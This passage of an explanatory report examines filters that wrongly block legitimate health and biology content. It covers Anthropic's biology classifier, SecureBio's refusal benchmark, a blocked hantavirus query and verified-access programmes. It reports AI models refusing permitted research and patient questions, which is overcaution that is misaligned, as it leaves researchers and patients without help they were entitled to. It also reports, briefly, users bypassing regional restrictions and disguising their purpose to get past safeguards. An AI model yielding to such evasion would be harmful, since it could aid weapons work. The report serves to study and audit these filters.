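| All fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Anthropic could report the same improvement with either new filter, even though one of them lets through ten dangerous requests a day. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. There may be good reason to keep the miss rate private, since attackers could use it to work out how many attempts they need. Publishing the rate at which harmless requests are blocked would help them much less.

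The 85 per cent figure is also an average over everyone who asks about biology. Many of them presumably want to understand a blood test. Fallbacks may have almost disappeared for those users while remaining as frequent as before for virologists.

### OpenAI, Google and the open models

OpenAI and Google have restricted biology questions more narrowly. OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 family "High" for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Yet GPT-5 answered nearly all the medical questions that Fable 5 refused. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a less capable model can do less damage. GPT-5 was almost a year older, and Okonkwo and colleagues found Fable 5 more accurate on the questions it did answer.

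*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, compares 52 models on 542 prompts that 15 specialists wrote by hand. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse to answer 249 of the prompts for anyone, and another 149 for anyone except verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects.

The least cautious model refused fewer than a tenth of the dangerous prompts, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The models differed much less on the harmless prompts, with many answering every one and the worst answering 75 per cent. Models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, but mainly those closest to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

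Google provides the best evidence that a developer can add protection without losing harmless answers. While SecureBio was preparing its results, Google added a filter outside the model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent, while its answers to harmless prompts did not get worse. Over the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro began to refuse fewer of the dangerous prompts and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Researchers therefore can't assume that an assistant that suits their work now will still suit it three months later.

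But 144 harmless prompts are a small sample of biology, and they are single questions from people who are not trying to hide anything. Anthropic designed its filter partly to stop people who disguise what they are doing, and SecureBio has not yet tested it against them. All such safeguards, broad or narrow, can be defeated. Looser filters also carry risks. The Next Web reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI had made it more capable, and that experts judged some of its answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts.

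Anthropic's filters did not loosen consistently after August. In September, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who work on the genetics of microbes, asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant chemical, helps to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so that a laboratory can find the pathogen's DNA. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5, the model it replaced, wrote a report that Quick graded at 75 per cent. Two Chinese models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85 per cent at their highest setting, and DeepSeek's report cost five cents.

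This result shows that a newer model can be less useful to a researcher than the one before, though one question graded by the person who wrote it is not enough to rank the models. Anthropic told Constantinides in a notice that Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. He also complains that the filters are erratic. In the same week, an Opus model refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a run of DNA letters of a fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

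The open models weaken the case for broad filters but do not eliminate it. If DeepSeek answers the question for five cents, a refusal by Opus 5.5 does not prevent anyone from getting that answer. But Anthropic is concerned about help that only the most capable models can give. A question that four open models answered well is a better example of a request in the safety margin than of one for such help.

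### The hantavirus outbreak

The most serious reported case of a blocked request occurred during a hantavirus outbreak in spring 2026. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information on pathogens. Hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, had killed three people on a cruise ship in the Atlantic. The CDC assigned more than 100 staff to its response, which ended on 24 June, according to AJMC (2026).

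That report is a single sentence that omits which model the researchers used, what they asked and whether the block delayed anything. The model was probably an earlier one than Fable 5, which was generally available for only a few days before the response ended. During the outbreak, pell, a user of the forum Hacker News, wrote in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude Opus 4.7 had paused the chat when asked how one would develop a hantavirus vaccine, and had offered an older model instead. This is one anonymous person's account, but it describes the kind of block that the CDC researchers would have met.

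The CDC's access to Claude is uncertain too. Its parent department had reportedly stopped using Claude by early May, after a dispute between Anthropic and the government, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The story could still be true, because the president had allowed agencies six months to phase Claude out, and an employee of another agency in the department told NOTUS that it still worked there just after staff were told by email to switch. If the story is right, the filter blocked people whose job was to contain the disease, and it could not identify them.

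### Danger and stigma

Anthropic's biology filter targets danger, not stigma. Fable 5 refused nearly every case like phenylketonuria, which carries little stigma, but answered more than 99 per cent of conversations about mental health. The two tests used different kinds of questions, and one may have taken place after the August change. Filters for sexual content, like Azure's, do target a subject that many people find embarrassing.

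The two kinds of block overlap when a stigmatized disease is also an infection. Since August, someone who has just learned that he has HIV should be able to ask Fable 5 about his test results. But a scientist's question about how the virus changes its surface to escape antibodies is a virology question, so it probably goes to Opus 5, even though anyone designing a vaccine has to understand this process. Influenza researchers have the same problem, but researchers who study how people with asthma use their inhalers do not. The rule applies to all viruses alike, but some of the burden still falls on patients whose disease has long been feared and neglected.

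Mpox is a harder case because the virus belongs to the same group as smallpox, one of the most feared potential weapons. In September Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts whose work could support biological weapons, and its examples included research on this group of viruses. It had found about 35 worrying research efforts over 30 days. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the people in the published cases were working scientists who had bypassed regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity.

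These cases support Anthropic's claim that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. They also show how little the company can learn from a conversation, since it acknowledged it could not be sure whether any of these scientists intended harm. Someone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve might hide her location just to get a better tool for studying mpox.

Toxicology may create a similar overlap for questions about drug use. A poisoner and a doctor who treats overdoses could both want to know how fentanyl stops a person's breathing. Anthropic has not explained which questions fall under its rules, so a doctor can only find out by asking and seeing which model replies.

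How much disease research a safety rule removes depends mostly on how broadly the rule is written. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes three filters for removing papers from a coronavirus research collection before training a model on it. The narrowest, a short list of precise terms, removed 0.46 per cent of the collection, while the broadest removed 70.40 per cent. A model trained on what the broadest filter left would have missed most of the literature on COVID-19, whether or not the missing papers could have helped anyone build a weapon.

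A fallback is a smaller loss to a researcher than that, because Opus 5 is a capable model and will often give the same answer. On the licensing exam, Opus 4.8 was nearly as accurate as Fable 5 was on the questions Fable 5 answered. The difference was much larger for specialist questions with images, where Fable 5 scored 80 per cent on the questions it answered and Opus 4.8 scored 62 per cent overall. An HIV researcher therefore loses most on her hardest questions, and she cannot easily tell when the better model would have given a different answer.

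## Ways to reduce wrongful blocking

An operator can keep a word list without blocking every text that matches it by filtering in two stages. The list quickly flags suspicious texts, and a slower check determines which of them to block.

### A second check

In the invented example of a million web pages, the word list flagged 16,000 harmful pages and 9,820 legitimate ones, 4,000 of them about HIV prevention. Suppose a classifier then checks every flagged page, keeping the block on 95 per cent of the harmful pages and lifting it from 90 per cent of the legitimate ones. That leaves 15,200 harmful pages and 982 legitimate ones blocked. Precision rises from 62 to 94 per cent, while recall falls only from 80 to 76 per cent.

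This assumes that the classifier is equally good on every subject. If "anal" and "sex" mostly appeared in pornography in its training examples, it might clear 90 per cent of the other legitimate pages but only 60 per cent of those on HIV:

| | Word list alone | Word list and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HIV pages wrongly blocked | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Other pages wrongly blocked | 5,820 | 582 |
| All wrongful blocks | 9,820 | 2,182 |
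| HIV pages as a share of wrongful blocks | 41% | 73% |

People looking for advice on HIV can open 2,400 more pages than before, but wrongful blocking has fallen faster on other subjects. The filter is now about 267 times as likely to block a legitimate HIV page as a legitimate page on another subject, up from 67 times. The operator may well decide that the problem is solved, because the overall false positive rate is down to 0.2 per cent and most of the people who used to complain no longer need to.

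The second check costs little because the classifier runs on only 25,820 of the million pages. At the Amazon price given earlier and about 2,400 characters a page, it would cost roughly $60, compared with $2,400 for checking all the pages. A person could check the 25,820 pages instead, but at half a minute each this would take 215 hours.

A less time-consuming option is to have a person review only the HIV pages that the classifier would still block, which a search for "HIV" would find. There would be fewer than 1,700 of these pages, including the harmful ones, and reviewing them would take about 14 hours. This only helps if the reviewer knows the subject, since Meta's human reviewers also made the wrong decision about the woman who mentioned fentanyl.

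In this example, a second check cannot find the 4,000 harmful pages that the list missed, and it also releases 800 that the list caught. The best real evidence comes from the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, where a classifier cleared 47 per cent of the documents that a word list had flagged. That figure covers all subjects, so it does not show whether the classifier cleared papers on HIV as often as papers on crops.

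### Exempt sources

A filter can also skip the keyword check for publishers the operator trusts, such as medical journals, hospitals and health agencies. This takes little work and can restore access to a lot of text, because a few large sites often account for many of the wrongful blocks.

If 1,200 of the 1,600 HIV pages still blocked in the example belong to such publishers, exempting them leaves 400 blocked pages, all from small charities, patients' forums and personal websites. A hospital's website can explain how a test works, but someone who wants to know how other people told their partners they had HIV will probably look on a forum.

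Small organizations are also the least likely to be on the allowlist. Whoever compiles it will think of the *BMJ* and the Mayo Clinic, but perhaps not of CP Teens UK until the charity has lost its pages. An operator can reduce this bias by publishing its criteria and letting anyone apply, though it then needs people to review the applications.

Trusted sources can also be slow to accept new evidence, as American health agencies were with the Swiss statement on HIV treatment. If an exempted clinic closes and lets its web address lapse, a pornographer can buy the address and inherit the exemption, so exemptions need checking from time to time.

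### Verified access for professionals

Developers of AI assistants can check who is asking a question, since exempting publishers doesn't help the people who use these assistants. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began giving approved biologists access to models with looser filters.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 for the professional research and development that Fable 5.1 still passes to an Opus model. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, explains that Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic says the programme also loosens the biology filters on Opus and Sonnet, which could help with requests like the one about saponin that Opus 5.5 refused.

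The restricted model can do work useful to drug researchers. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and sent the designs to outside laboratories. Nearly half of them worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. On a broader test of scientific work, the filter seems to lower performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3 per cent for the November version of Mythos and 74.6 per cent for the matching version of Fable, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. But an average over many scientific tasks could hide a much larger loss in virology.

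OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its main models, and a separate scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. When GPT-Rosalind came out in April 2026, OpenAI offered it to selected business customers that worked to improve human health and had strong security (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In June, the company opened the preview to eligible organizations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

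| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organizations doing biomedical research; in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was open only to US organizations | Mythos, and looser biology filters on Opus and Sonnet |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organizations whose mission fits the proposed research | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
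| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organizations with a business agreement; laboratories at US universities | A model built for the life sciences |

Under OpenAI's terms for its main models, an applicant must prove her identity, affiliation and authority to act for her organization. The terms also call for channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person to oversee access. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can end its access at any time without a refund. A four-person sexual health charity probably doesn't have the staff to meet these requirements, though a pharmaceutical company does.

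Patients can't qualify, because they don't apply as organizations. This excludes people who have contributed a good deal to medicine. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists taught themselves enough immunology to win changes in how researchers ran drug trials. A similar activist today would probably have to ask a weaker model about virology.

Students depend on their institutions for access. OpenAI's approved uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a university could get access for a virology class. A student working alone could not, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription doesn't provide access to the model. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, announced in August, also requires the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution to qualify before adding anyone else. According to Anthropic, biologists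 and chemists on the plan were still limited to Opus models when it was announced.

Access also depends on country. Nearly two-thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, but OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is only for laboratories at American universities. A laboratory in Nairobi would need a business agreement. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to admit more organizations in the US and abroad. In November it invited organizations to apply through an expanded programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

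Approval may also reduce a researcher's privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to watch for misuse. It is building a system that leaves the data in the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, Anthropic lets some cybersecurity customers keep existing agreements that it will store none of their data, but it announces no such exception for life scientists. A hospital that wants to analyse HIV patients' records may find the 30-day retention hard to accept.

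The argument for verifying users is still strong, because two people can ask the same question for opposite reasons and no filter can tell them apart from the wording. SecureBio reserved 27 per cent of its test prompts for verified researchers, and a better classifier could not settle those cases. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

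Credential checks are less effective against insiders. The people whose accounts Anthropic blocked in September included working scientists, some of whom might have passed such a check. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has approved or refused, or how often approved users still run into the filters, so nobody can say how much wrongful blocking these programmes have prevented.

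### Notice, reasons and appeal

People cannot challenge a filter if they don't know it has acted. Notifying users is often easy. POPLINE's search page, for example, could have displayed a notice that it had ignored the word "abortion".

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, ranks it lower or suspends an account for breaking its rules generally has to tell the user which rule applied and whether software was involved. This duty therefore covers shadowbanning. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that X had broken this duty when it made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, harder to find. X's software had reacted to his post about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material.

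Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the decision entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, although its decision does not bind the platform. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

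People mostly pursue a dispute when they think they have a good case, so that figure doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong. The Camdenton school district's record of granting about 80 per cent of unblocking requests has the same limitation. Still, both figures show that review often changes the result.

Appeals alone restore very few pages. If the publishers of one in 20 of the 2,182 wrongly blocked pages in the example appeal, and all of them win, the filter still blocks 2,073 legitimate pages. To do better, the operator has to treat each successful appeal as evidence against the rule that caused the block. Camdenton unblocked only the sites the ACLU had named. An operator could instead suspend any list entry once reviewers have reversed, say, half of the blocks it caused.

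Appealing can also expose the person who does it, as the Camdenton student feared. A form that didn't ask for a name would have met her objection. When a platform explains its decisions, abusers can learn which words to avoid. The platform can limit this risk by showing users only the passage in their own text that caused the block, much as Twitch's AutoMod does.

The act does not help a student behind a school filter or a scientist who has lost a grant, and small companies are exempt from its rules on complaints. Giving notice is hardly practical when a developer filters training data, because it may remove 30 million pages at once. The developer can instead publish the removed pages separately so that others can check them, as the Allen Institute did with C4.

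### Publishing lists and error rates

If a filter's word list is public, outsiders can test it without the operator's permission, as they did with C4's. An operator that worries about evasion could publish the list's ordinary words, such as "sex" and "suicide", and show the coded slang of child abusers only to auditors who agree to keep it secret. Abusers would learn little from the published words because they already guess that a filter looks for "sex".

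Error rates are useful only if they are broken down by subject. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest platforms must do so for each official EU language. It doesn't require figures by subject, so a platform can comply without revealing how accurately it moderates posts about endometriosis.

The operator also has to say exactly what it counted. In August, Anthropic reported an 85 per cent reduction in biology fallbacks of all kinds. In September, it applied the same figure to "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions", a category that leaves out most professional research.

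To measure error rates by subject, the operator has to collect legitimate texts on each subject and run them through the filter. If the filter wrongly blocks 16 per cent of legitimate pages on HIV, a test of 1,000 such pages would usually give a figure within about two percentage points of that rate. The main expense is paying people to read the pages first and confirm that they are legitimate.

### An audit with matched pairs

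A gap between two subjects may come from differences in the length or style of the texts. Matched pairs remove that explanation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant's filter treats HIV worse than diabetes. She collects 1,000 harmless questions that make sense for either disease, such as "How do I tell my new boyfriend that I have HIV?", and makes a copy of each that names diabetes instead. She then submits all 2,000 in random order, each in a new conversation. The results might be:

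| | Diabetes version blocked | Diabetes version answered |
|---|---|---|
| HIV version blocked | 5 | 30 |
| HIV version answered | 10 | 955 |

The filter blocked 35 of the HIV questions (3.5 per cent) and 15 of the diabetes questions (1.5 per cent). To test whether this difference could be chance, the auditor looks only at the 40 pairs in which the filter blocked one version and not the other. It blocked the HIV version in 30 of these pairs and the diabetes version in 10. If the disease made no difference, the filter would be equally likely to block either version, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 450 such tests.

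She should decide before the test what will count as disproportionate. A reasonable rule is that the filter must block the HIV versions at least one percentage point more often, and that a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 20. With 40 unequal pairs, a split of 27 to 13 would just meet both conditions. Without the first condition, she could fault a filter in a very large audit for a difference too small for anyone to notice.

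A thousand pairs of questions is enough to detect moderate differences. If the true refusal rates were 3 per cent for HIV and 1 per cent for diabetes, the audit would detect the gap nearly nine times in ten, while one with 100 pairs would almost always miss it. Auditing assistants that refuse fewer than one question in 200 would require several thousand pairs.

The auditor should write separate questions instead of putting different names into 20 stock sentences. Pairs made from the same sentence tend to get the same result, so 1,000 of them contain much less information than 1,000 separate questions. If she compares 20 stigmatized conditions with diabetes, one may well fail by chance, so she should lower the significance threshold from one in 20 to one in 400. The hypothetical HIV result would still count as disproportionate.

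Matched pairs miss wrongful blocks of questions that apply to only one of the diseases. A question about condoms and anal sex has no sensible diabetes version, so the auditor has to leave it out, even though a filter is likely to block it. She therefore also needs the sample of real HIV texts described above. She should include some harmful texts on both diseases too, because an operator could close the gap by letting through abuse of people with HIV.

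The result applies only to the version of the filter she tested, and operators change their filters without notice. A hospital or library that buys a filter could require the vendor to repeat the audit after each major update and publish the results by subject. The vendor is most likely to agree to this before the buyer signs the contract.
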